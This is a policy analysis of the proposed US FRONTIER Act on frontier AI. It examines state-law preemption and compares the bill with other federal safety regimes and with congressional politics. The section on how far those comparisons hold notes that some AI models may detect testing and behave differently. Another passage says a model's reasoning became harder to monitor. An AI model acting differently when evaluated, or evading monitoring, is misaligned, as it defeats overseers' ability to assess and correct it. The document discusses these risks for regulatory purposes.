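An expiry date might make a ceiling more acceptable. Developers would get a few years of uniform rules while the Commerce Department hired staff, licensed assessors and learned which requirements worked. States would get their powers back when the ceiling expired, unless Congress voted to extend it. They would not have to pass their existing laws again, because preemption normally makes a state law unenforceable without repealing it. If the ceiling expired in 2030 and California had not repealed SB 53, the state could resume enforcing it.

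A deadline would also give developers a reason to negotiate. Under a permanent ceiling they have little reason to support amendments, since they already have what they want.

The main objection is that AI may change too much in those three years for a legislature to ignore. Bullock thinks losing the state laws that would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029 matters far more than losing existing ones, because he expects the risks to grow and become harder to deny. He also fears that Congress would leave an inadequate 2026 framework in place indefinitely. An expiry date helps with that concern, though Congress could renew the bar when it ran out, and developers would lobby hard for renewal.

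Under the June draft, the bar on state law and the federal duties on transparency and outside review would expire together, so supporters of regulation would have to bargain for renewal to keep the duties. If the duties were permanent and only the bar expired, developers would need a new deal, and Congress could ask them for stronger safeguards in return. None of the four proposals combines permanent duties with a temporary ceiling, although this would protect states more than any other kind of ceiling.

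The expiry date would have to allow for the slow start of the federal system. If a three-year ceiling began in July 2027 and the first IVO report arrived at the end of 2029, states would wait about two and a half years for an assessment, and Congress would have only about six months of results to study before deciding on renewal. Congress would do better to start the three years when the first federal assessments begin and leave state audit laws in force until then.

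## What other product-safety regimes show

Congress has imposed federal safety duties in exchange for limits on state law before, most directly for medical devices in 1976 and chemicals in 2016. It has also regulated drugs, cars, aircraft and company accounts, under laws that differ on who checks the product and who can stop it.

| Regime | Who writes the standard | What the company must document | Who verifies | Who can stop the product | State law and lawsuits |
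|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription drugs | Congress; the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies it | Trials, labels, side effects | FDA, before sale | FDA | Suits over warnings can usually proceed against brand-name makers |
| High-risk medical devices | Congress; FDA applies it | Tests, labels, injuries, malfunctions | FDA, before sale | FDA | Federal law bars extra state requirements and most suits |
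| Motor vehicles | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Certification, defects | The manufacturer; NHTSA spot-checks | NHTSA, by recall | State standards must match federal ones; most suits can proceed |
| Aircraft | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Design, tests, safety analyses | FAA, and manufacturers' staff acting for it | FAA | States do not certify aircraft; many suits can proceed |
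| Industrial chemicals | Congress; the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applies it | Production, uses, known risks | EPA | EPA | Many state limits give way once EPA acts; suits can proceed |
| Company accounts | A private board, under federal supervision | Yearly accounts, internal controls | Private auditors, whom a public board inspects | Federal regulators can halt trading in the shares | States can prosecute fraud; investors can sue |
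| FRONTIER Act | The developer, above a federal minimum | Framework, model reports, incidents | Private auditors, plus IVOs for the largest developers | Secretary of Commerce, for imminent catastrophic risk | States lose some disclosure, audit and incident rules; suits against developers can proceed |

In the existing regimes, someone other than the company sets the standard. A carmaker, for example, cannot choose how hard a crash-test dummy may hit the steering wheel. The FRONTIER Act would leave most developers to set their own limits above the federal minimum.

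### Drugs and medical devices

A company that wants to sell a new prescription drug must show the FDA, usually through controlled trials, that the drug is safe and that it works. The FDA also approves the wording of the label. After launch, the maker has 15 days to report any serious side effect that the label does not mention.

Medical device makers must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, normally within 30 days. They must also report malfunctions that would probably cause a death or serious injury if they happened again. For example, if a heart pump stops for a minute, its maker must report the failure even if the patient recovers. The FRONTIER Act has no such rule for near misses.

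The FDA approves a drug when its benefits outweigh its risks, which is close to the standard IVOs would apply to AI models. The test works better for drugs because a trial can measure both the benefits and the risks. It also works better because the patient who bears the risk gets the benefit, whereas a pandemic that an AI model helped cause would kill people who had never used the model.

Approval has drawbacks too. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the flow of new drugs had fallen by more than half after Congress began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. He compared the number of new drugs with a forecast based on the market before the change. Critics answered that the number was already falling before 1962 and that it fell in other countries too.

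Two Supreme Court cases show how federal review affects injured patients' lawsuits. Diana Levine lost her arm after a clinician injected the drug Phenergan, and a Vermont jury found that its maker, Wyeth, had not adequately warned of the danger. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wyeth v Levine* (2009) records that the FDA had approved the drug in 1955 and later approved changes to its label. Wyeth argued that it could not obey both the FDA and the jury. The Court rejected this argument 6 to 3. Crowell & Moring's *Wyeth v. Levine* explains that an FDA rule let the company strengthen a warning on its own, and that there was no evidence the agency would have rejected the change.

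Charles Riegel sued Medtronic after a balloon catheter burst in his artery, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 8 to 1. An express preemption clause in federal law bars state requirements for medical devices that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, the clause defeats claims over a fully approved device's design, testing, manufacturing or labeling to the extent that those claims go beyond federal requirements. A patient can still sue a company for violating the federal requirements.

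The cases therefore differ mainly because Congress put no such clause in the law on prescription drugs. The depth of federal review also matters. In 1996 the Court allowed a suit over a pacemaker that had reached the market through a shortcut, which requires the maker to show only that a device is substantially equivalent to an older one. The FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a shortcut review, too little to prove that a product is safe, and about 1,200 on a full one.

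Preemption can also depend on whether a company was free to do more than the federal minimum. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted suits over the labels of generic drugs, because their makers must copy the brand-name label and could not have added a warning on their own. A patient's right to sue could therefore depend on whether the pharmacist dispensed the brand-name drug or the generic.

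A developer under the FRONTIER Act would be in much the same position as Wyeth. It would not need approval to release a model, or permission to add a warning or a safeguard. If Congress moved to prior approval, developers would probably ask for the protection Medtronic got in *Riegel*, and they would have a better case for it.

The 1976 device law is also the closest historical match to the bargain now under discussion. Its preemption clause followed years of state action: the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Riegel* that California had required approval of medical devices before sale since 1970, and it cited a count of 13 state device statutes by 1976. The federal law let states ask the FDA to exempt a stricter rule from preemption, which section 9 of the FRONTIER Act does not. States lost some of their powers but got full federal review of the riskiest new devices in exchange, whereas section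 9 would take less power from the states and offer them less in return.

### Motor vehicles

Under a 1966 law, NHTSA writes safety standards and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them. No official approves a new car before it goes on sale. NHTSA buys and tests some cars, and it can order a recall if a model doesn't meet a standard or has a dangerous defect. Self-certification works reasonably well because the standards describe tests that anyone with the equipment can repeat. If an AI developer promises "appropriate" safeguards in its framework, testers have nothing comparable to measure.

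Vehicle standards have the best evidence of success of any of these regimes. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) examined their costs and benefits from 1968 to 2019 for NHTSA. According to Collision Repair Mag, they found that the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths and 49 million injuries, and produced $17.3 trillion in benefits at a cost of roughly $1 trillion. Even if the true benefit were a quarter of that, it would still be about four times the cost.

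These figures come from the agency that wrote the standards, but its method is sound. NHTSA's researchers analyze real crashes to estimate how much a technology such as an airbag reduces the chance of death, then estimate how many more people would have died without it. An earlier NHTSA study found that such technologies saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). Seat belts accounted for 329,715 of them. Federal standards were not responsible for the whole total. The count starts eight years before the first standards took effect, so it includes equipment that companies installed without a federal requirement. Seat belts also save only people who wear them, and state laws did much to raise their use from about 14% in the early 1980s to about 90%.

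Leon Robertson, an injury epidemiologist, made a far higher estimate of 5.8 million deaths prevented from 1968 to 2015. Jensen reports that this estimate covers both federal and state policies, including the enforcement of drunk-driving laws. The two estimates differ mainly in what they count and what they assume would have happened otherwise, but both suggest that regulation saved a great many lives.

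The duty to report defects has worked less well. Some General Motors staff knew of a faulty ignition switch about ten years before the company recalled the cars in 2014, and the company's compensation fund linked the switch to 124 deaths. NHTSA fined General Motors $35 million for reporting late. That was the legal maximum at the time, and it equaled about two hours of the company's revenue. The FRONTIER Act's daily fines improve on this because they grow for as long as a developer hides an incident.

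The Supreme Court has twice considered whether a carmaker that met the federal standard could still be sued for not doing more. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the driver of a 1987 Honda argued that it should have had an airbag. She lost because the Transportation Department had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraints, which a state verdict requiring airbags would have removed. The Regulatory Review's *Federal Regulation Does Not Pre-empt Tort Claim* explains that the department allowed the choice because it feared the public would not accept airbags.

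In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), a passenger died in a minivan seat that had only a lap belt, and her family argued that it should have had a shoulder belt. Federal rules allowed either type, but the Supreme Court let the suit proceed because the agency had offered that choice for reasons of cost and design. SCOTUSblog concludes that the decision limits *Geier* to cases where the agency's records show a significant commitment to manufacturer choice.

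The FRONTIER Act also leaves choices to companies, including where to set capability thresholds. Suppose the victims of an attack argue that Cedar, the hypothetical very large developer, should have set a lower threshold for help with bioweapons. Cedar would reply that Congress left the threshold to developers. To win under *Williamson*, it would have to show that giving developers this choice served an important federal purpose, for example that Commerce wanted them to try different thresholds and learn which worked. The bill calls the federal rules "minimum requirements", which helps the victims. But if the Under Secretary explained that the rules deliberately let developers try different approaches, that explanation could defeat lawsuits years later.

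Section 9's savings clause would not fully protect these suits. In *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated its view that a savings clause does not stop ordinary conflict preemption. The vehicle law provided that meeting a federal standard does not exempt a company from liability, yet Honda still won in *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* If Congress wants victims to be able to sue a developer that met the federal minimum, it should state that the minimum does not conflict with a verdict requiring more.

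### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

The FAA must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can use it, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer. At Boeing, employees called authorized representatives review designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. Aircraft have millions of parts, and the people who understand them best usually work for the manufacturer. AI has the same problem, because the people who understand a model best usually work for its developer.

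The Boeing 737 MAX received its certificate in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered new software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had let MCAS act on a single sensor and had not told pilots that MCAS existed. The grounding that followed lasted 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area.

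The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is a Democratic staff report and should be read with some caution, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own records. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorized representatives who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2013, one representative agreed not to emphasize that MCAS was a new function, because Boeing feared that emphasizing it would lead to more certification work and pilot training. Committee staff found no evidence that the representative told the FAA.

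A nonpartisan audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general supports the main criticism. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that staff acting for the FAA were independent enough.

The 737 MAX passed its compliance checks and was still unsafe. A compliance audit could fail in the same way, and more easily, because the FAA at least had standards that Boeing had not written.

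When MCAS activated in a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA and had no duty to do so. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives requires a very large developer to give its IVO access to records "upon request", but likewise imposes no general duty to volunteer unfavorable information. An IVO cannot request a test result if it does not know the test took place. Congress should require developers to hand over any result that suggests a safeguard may fail.

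The bill could also repeat the mistake made with the Boeing 737 MAX over what counts as new. A changed model needs a new transparency report only if the change is a "substantial modification", so a developer would save time by calling a change minor, as Boeing did. The MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967, so it would help if the Under Secretary's criteria also covered a series of small changes.

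After the crashes, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen During Full T&I Committee Markup* (2020) presented a bipartisan bill to reform the system, and Congress enacted a version of it that December. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more say over who acts on the agency's behalf.

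### Chemicals: a bipartisan bargain and its results

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the EPA power to collect information on chemicals and restrict dangerous ones. It let about 60,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without a safety review. A new chemical could go on sale after 90 days if the EPA did nothing. The agency tried to ban most uses of asbestos in 1989, but an appeals court threw out most of the ban two years later, partly because the EPA had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome option. Over four decades, the EPA used the law's main power to restrict only a handful of existing chemicals.

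States began writing their own rules, and companies that had been content with a weak federal law now wanted a stronger one that would limit the states. Congress overhauled the law in 2016. The House passed the final bill 403 to 12, and the Senate passed it by voice vote. The EPA must now make a safety finding before a new chemical goes on sale, and it must review existing chemicals by set deadlines, without considering cost at that stage. It no longer has to choose the least burdensome restriction.

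In exchange, states lost some of their power, though on much more careful terms than section 9 offers:

- a state generally cannot add a new restriction once the EPA has restricted a chemical or found it safe, but only for the uses and risks that the EPA considered;
- new state restrictions must usually wait while the EPA evaluates a high-priority chemical;
- restrictions that states had imposed before 22 April 2016 stay in force;
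- states can still require companies to report and disclose information that federal law does not already require;
- a state can apply for a waiver.

A cutoff date like the one in April 2016 would remove most of the uncertainty over the word "new" in section 9. The chemicals law limits state bans but lets states require extra disclosure, whereas section 9 would do roughly the opposite.

The federal government has been slow to deliver its side of the bargain. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that the EPA had missed most of its deadlines and finished fewer than one in ten reviews of new chemicals within 90 days. The EPA first restricted a chemical based on one of the new evaluations in March 2024, when it banned the main form of asbestos still in use. It has also rewritten its rules for evaluating risk after a change of administration, and proposed changing them again in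 2025.

Most of the preemption depends on EPA action, so states could still protect the public during these delays. Maine and Minnesota, for example, have restricted many products containing PFAS, a group of long-lasting synthetic chemicals. Section 9, by contrast, would take effect even if the new Commerce office had no staff. The EPA was 46 years old when Congress gave it these duties and still fell badly behind, so a new office is unlikely to do better in its first 180 days.

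### Private auditors after Enron

Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts from investors. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit and required the lead audit partner to rotate every five years. It also created a public board to inspect auditors, funded partly by a levy on public companies.

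Companies still pay their own auditors, so the precedent supports using private auditors paid by the companies they check, provided that someone oversees those auditors. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and reviews a selection of their audits. It found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The board tends to pick risky audits, so these rates don't represent the whole profession, but they suggest that even experienced auditors using standard methods make many mistakes.

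Inspection seems to help. Some countries barred the board's inspectors, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors who faced possible inspection with auditors who did not. Those who faced it warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. The countries differed in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment would be. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order repeat assessments but does not require regular ones, and this evidence suggests that it should.

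The audit market also suggests that authorities are reluctant to shut down a firm when few others can replace it. Criminal charges destroyed Andersen and left four large auditors. In 2005, prosecutors found that one of the four, KPMG, had sold illegal tax shelters, but they settled with it, probably in part because losing another firm would have done too much damage. If only two or three IVOs could assess a frontier developer, the Under Secretary would be just as reluctant to revoke any of their licenses.

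### How far does the comparison hold?

The regimes that work best have three advantages. Engineers know how a car or a pacemaker commonly fails, they agree on tests that predict those failures, and the product a customer buys is close enough to the one they tested. Frontier models have few of these advantages. Their developers keep discovering new abilities and new kinds of misbehavior, and a model's behavior can change with an update, a different set of tools or a cleverly worded request. Unlike bridges and brakes, models also face attackers who study their defenses and can keep trying until something works.

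Rarity causes a further problem. There were 30,800 fatal car crashes in 2012 alone, so researchers could learn within a few years whether a new technology saved lives. No AI model has caused a catastrophe of the kind the bill defines. If p is the yearly chance that one model causes a catastrophe, the chance of n model-years passing without one is

(1 − p)^n

To be 95% confident that the chance of a catastrophe in a year of one model's use is below 1 in 1,000, one would need about 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe, assuming each model-year is independent and equally risky. A drug company can get the same assurance about a side effect from a single trial of 3,000 patients if none of them has it. Nobody will have 3,000 model-years of experience with today's frontier models, or even with models much like them.

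Like some AI models, other products can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Volkswagen programmed about half a million diesel cars in the United States to recognize an official emissions test and reduce their pollution while it lasted. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. University researchers discovered the difference by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment on board. Testers can similarly watch AI models in ordinary use. But unlike Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote the software that detected the test, an AI developer may not know that its model behaves differently when tested.

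These differences weaken the case for copying car standards or drug trials. They weaken the comparison with financial auditing less, because companies also differ from one another and change every day. Auditors handle this by examining records, controls and incentives as well as the final numbers. An AI auditor could do the same, but that would not show whether a model is safe.

### Did disclosure come before standards?

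Supporters of documentation duties reply that other industries also began without agreed tests, and that disclosure and accident reports supplied the knowledge for later standards. The history partly supports this.

Company accounts are the best example of auditing improving after disclosure became mandatory. Laws of 1933 and 1934 required companies that sold shares to the public to publish audited accounts, before the accounting profession had a settled body of standards. In 1938 investigators found that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented about $19 million of assets, including inventory in warehouses that did not exist. Its auditors had not physically checked the inventory, and the profession soon made such checks a normal part of an audit.

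Drug law also began with labels, and Congress added a safety requirement only after a disaster. A 1906 law banned false labels and required makers to list certain dangerous ingredients, but did not require safety testing. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Officials could seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. Congress required evidence of safety the next year, a change that more than three decades of labeling had done little to bring about.

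Other regimes do not fit the pattern. The first federal vehicle standards took effect in 1968, seven years before the government began a national database of fatal crashes. University researchers, however, had been studying crash injuries since the 1950s. Federal aircraft certification and accident investigation began under the same law in 1926. The FDA began requiring reports of device injuries years after the 1976 law on device approval. In these cases, incident data mostly helped officials improve existing standards.

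The chemicals law shows what can happen when an agency collects information but finds it very hard to act. A separate disclosure program did better. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress required American factories to publish how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half from 1988 to 1999, though some of that decline probably came from other pollution laws or from changes in how factories counted. The economist James Hamilton found that companies in the first published data lost an average of about $4 million in market value on the day it came out. The program gave investors and neighbors numbers they could compare between factories and from year to year, which today's system cards rarely do.

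The FRONTIER Act would help turn incident reports into standards. The Under Secretary would review every report from developers, revisit the minimum requirements each year and, from January 2028, send Congress anonymized totals. But outside researchers could learn little from totals about why a safeguard failed. Pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential reports of near misses to a NASA program since 1976. NASA removes the names and publishes many of the accounts. A similar collection of AI incident reports would be more useful than a yearly count, and Congress could require one before there is agreement on what a safe model is.

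## Can these duties anchor a bipartisan law? The argument premise by premise

The case for building a bipartisan federal law around safety documents has five premises:

1. Members of both parties accept duties to disclose catastrophic risk.
2. Leading developers already do most of what such a law would require, so it would cost them little.
3. The disclosures give the government and the public information they can use.
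4. Developers will accept binding duties in return for one national rule.
5. Enough lawmakers will accept some preemption of state law.

If all five premises are true, Congress has the basis for a deal that requires documents and audits in exchange for limits on the states.

### Do both parties accept disclosure?

LegiScan lists six sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, three from each party. All six are well placed because they sit on the two committees that received the bill. Obernolte, Lori Trahan, Erin Houchin and Scott Peters are on Energy and Commerce, and Scott Franklin and Suhas Subramanyam are on Science. Houchin, an Indiana Republican, argued for disclosure in a release from Trahan two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. She called the attack "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

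Some of the outside support comes from the right. Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, released 28 July 2026, quotes nine organizations in favor of the bill, including the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Its Samuel Hammond likes that the bill focuses on a handful of companies and leaves others alone. Encode, which usually wants stricter rules than Hammond does, called the bill a step in the right direction.

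The newest evidence is the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran launched on 19 November. A caucus is an informal group of members and has no power to advance a bill. According to Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026), this one will endorse existing bipartisan bills, draft new ones and arrange briefings after serious incidents. Eight of its 29 founding members are Republicans, including three from Utah, where the White House had helped defeat a Republican's transparency bill nine months earlier. Trahan and Obernolte both joined, which was probably easier because the announcement takes no position on preemption.

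Eight Republicans are still a small fraction of the party the president leads. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) describes the White House's opposition to regulating AI as steadfast. In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of any approach that imposes strict requirements on companies. Trump's 2 June executive order on AI security set up voluntary testing and, MeriTalk notes, expressly ruled out using it for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

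A defender of the bill can correctly answer that Trump could sign a disclosure law without contradicting his own order, because disclosure is not licensing. But the White House called the Utah bill unfixable, even though that bill required little more than published plans and incident reports.

Polls suggest that Republican voters are less hostile to regulation than the White House is. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if development slows, including almost 80% of Republicans. He does not name the pollster, but the figures are close to those in a Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults from the spring of 2025. Gallup offered a choice between keeping rules for "AI safety and data security" even if that meant slower development, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Because the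 first option combined the two concerns, people who cared only about data security would also have chosen it. The question also didn't specify whether Congress or the states should write the rules.

The exit poll from November has a similar problem. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% called "AI and data centers" a major or crucial influence on how they voted. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, so many of the 56% may have been thinking about their electricity bills. These polls are decent evidence that voters want Congress to act on AI, but very weak evidence that they want transparency reports.

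Even so, this premise is well supported. Most of the dispute over the bill has been about the states and the audits, and hardly anyone in Congress has argued that developers should be allowed to keep catastrophic risks secret.

### What would it cost?

The leading developers already publish frameworks and system cards, and they are about to start paying for outside checks. On 3 December, the six companies that had signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review its compliance by 31 January 2027. A company that has already hired an auditor would struggle to argue that it can't afford a yearly audit. The most expensive federal duty, the adequacy assessment,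 would apply to roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill.

The largest figure on the other side comes from Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta. In November 2025, he estimated that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast.

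CCIA arrives at $561 billion by reasoning that state laws slow the adoption of AI, that faster adoption would make the economy more productive, and that a more productive economy pays more tax. Even if CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity are right, little of the gain would come from removing the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, because those laws put no duties on the hospitals and banks that would adopt AI. If the three laws caused 1% of the supposed slowdown, removing them would bring in about $5.6 billion in tax over a decade. The estimate is also older than the FRONTIER Act, so it can't include the cost of the federal duties that developers would take on in exchange.

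Nobody has yet done an audit under Illinois' law, so any estimate of the cost is a guess. Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit in 2000, or roughly $50 million in today's money. Paying $50 million every year would take about 0.5% of the revenue of Cedar, the invented very large developer. It would take a sixth of the revenue of Birch, the invented mid-sized one, though less than 4% of what Birch spends on AI, and auditing a smaller company should be much cheaper.

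Besides cost, the industry has complained about confidentiality. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, another trade group, told Roll Call that the audits and data-sharing in the June draft could expose trade secrets and private records. The July bill partly addresses his concern by letting a developer make auditors read sensitive files on its premises and stop them from taking copies.

The duties are cheap partly because developers would write their own frameworks. Acting on what they find is expensive. OpenAI's extra monitoring takes roughly 20% more computing power on its most capable training runs, and Anthropic's chief executive thought a six-week delay was very substantial. If the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set demanding minimum requirements, the law would achieve more, but the claim that the duties cost developers little would no longer be true.

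### Can anyone use the information?

Outsiders have already learned things they needed to know from system cards, such as that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but developers explain poorly in them how they decided that their safeguards were good enough. Incident reports look more valuable. California's attorney general had to subpoena information about the Hugging Face attack, and he says most of what he received was public.

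J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen objected to the June draft in the Washington Examiner, saying that without federal workers to enforce it, the law is "just words on paper". His objection applies more strongly to the July bill, which dropped the $100 million a year that the draft would have authorized. As a remedy, Wiblin suggests funding the federal testing center through one of the spending or defense bills that a president finds hard to veto. Congress could fund the Under Secretary's office the same way.

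The documents also don't cover some of what Congress seems likely to ask. Wiblin would like company staff to answer questions under oath, including which models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are training now, with how much computing power, and whether any of them has withheld safety test results because they were too embarrassing. The FRONTIER Act would make very little of this public. A transparency report is due only at release, summaries of internal risk would go to the Under Secretary, and Congress would get anonymized incident totals, beginning in January 2028. The new caucus wants to brief members quickly after an incident, but it would depend on what companies and officials chose to tell it.

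Democrats will run congressional committees from January and can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without any new law, which slightly weakens the case for the bill. But committees hold hearings after someone already knows there is something to ask about, and a 72-hour reporting rule is meant to ensure that officials find out. The premise holds for incident reports if somebody is paid to read them, and is about half true for system cards.

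### Would developers take the trade?

Two of them have more or less offered it, OpenAI in its June blueprint for a federal law and Anthropic in its October draft bill. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, sounded flexible at a 1 December panel that Keith covered. He said the real question is whether the country has a harmonized approach, and that preemption for its own sake isn't the objective.

Yet none of the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in July was a developer or an industry trade group. Two of them, Fathom and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), exist to promote outside verification of AI, so their support for the audits is unsurprising. Schruers also said that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure. This is a fair point, but requiring it could delay audits for years.

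Google's and Meta's positions are harder to determine. Google signed the European Union's code of practice and Meta refused to, but both signed the White House accord. Signing an accord that no court can enforce is little evidence that a company would accept fines of up to $1 million a day. The accord may even make a statute less attractive to the two companies, because it lets them say they have outside auditors while remaining free to dismiss those auditors.

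Investors have pushed much harder for a single national rule than for any duties to go with it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose a patchwork of state AI laws. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The word "developers" in this premise is therefore misleading, because the companies' positions differ. Anthropic would probably accept a trade close to the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI might, and there is little evidence about the others.

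The prospect of more state AI laws could make developers more willing to accept a federal one. According to Lau and colleagues, the November elections gave Democrats 30 governorships and full control of six more state governments. In May, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. If a dozen states now write their own frontier laws, a single national rule will be worth much more to developers than it was in July.

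### How much preemption will lawmakers accept?

Three Democrats backed the FRONTIER Act with the ceiling in section 9. Other Democrats accept preemption in principle. Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats have since elected to their fourth-ranking post, told Broadband Breakfast in December 2025 that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a reasonable standard. Narrowing the clause also reassured some skeptics. Nat Purser of AVERI, for example, had worried about the June draft but found the July version encouraging.

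The list of opponents is longer, and it doesn't follow party lines.

| Opponent | Objection | Text it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 203 state lawmakers from 42 states | Companies would use the clause in court to strike down state laws | June draft |
| Rep. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican | Federal preemption is a "non-starter" | June draft, but the objection is general |
| Leaders of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions | It blocks responsible state laws and favors a few huge companies | June draft |
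| Tech Oversight Project | It trades away child safety, civil rights and consumer laws for nothing | June draft |
| Alliance for Secure AI | State laws already do more for Americans | June draft |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | The clause starts at once, never expires and could reach laws protecting patients and consumers | Both |

The state lawmakers behind the 16 June letter included Republicans such as Doug Fiefia of Utah, Broadband Breakfast reports. Both unions belong to the AFL-CIO, the largest American labor federation, whose views matter a great deal to Democrats.

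Most of these people were objecting to a three-year freeze on laws about developing AI. The July clause is far narrower, so some of them might accept it. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, led by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, still objected to the clause after reading the new text, though it credited the sponsors with fixing some of the problems. The group had also run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Even AVERI, a supporter, wanted the state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

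Trahan responded in November by turning the clause into a floor. This change meets most of the objections in the table, but it also removes most of what developers would have gained.

### What the elections changed

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. The table shows how a bill that every Democrat supports would fare if every member votes.

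| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

When Trahan and Obernolte wrote the bill, Republicans controlled both chambers and she needed him. From January she won't need any Republican votes to pass it in the House, so it is much less surprising that she may go ahead without his agreement. But a bill with no Republican author would have a harder time winning the support of four Republican senators, and would look to the president like his opponents' work.

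Four is a realistic number. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably reach 60 votes, and he names Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as Republicans who have led the push for one. Blackburn also helped lead the revolt against the 2025 moratorium, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. A ceiling might therefore lose the votes of the Republican senators who most want to regulate AI.

So preemption is more likely to be needed for Trump's signature than for 60 votes. He has shown that he will sign a bipartisan bill if it gives him enough of what he wants. On 3 December he signed a law that speeds up federal permits for energy and infrastructure projects and requires new data centers to plan for the cost of their extra electricity, as Neenan (2026) describes in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*. The Senate had advanced what appears to be the same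 bill by 73 to 25 in November. The White House got something it badly wanted and accepted a duty on AI companies in return. A law on frontier AI could work the same way, but there the White House wants to end state regulation of AI development in general. Section 9 offered much less than that, and a floor offers even less.

Democrats can wait, because if nothing passes, California's law stays in force, those of New York and Illinois take effect on schedule, and friendly governors can sign more. Lieu has said that he would reject a bill that stops states from going beyond the federal standard. He is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, which would set a federal minimum and could end up competing with Trahan's.

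### The last weeks of the 119th Congress

*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Subramanyam had hoped for a committee vote in September and wanted to add language on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face attack. LegiScan's September record showed no action since July, and as of late November Trahan had not released the full text of her rewrite. Lieu wanted Congress to pass his kill switch bill before the session ended, but it had not left committee either.

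The AI measures advancing in Congress are about China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defense bill. She doesn't mention safety frameworks or preemption. A bipartisan deal is easier to reach on export controls because no state has to give anything up.

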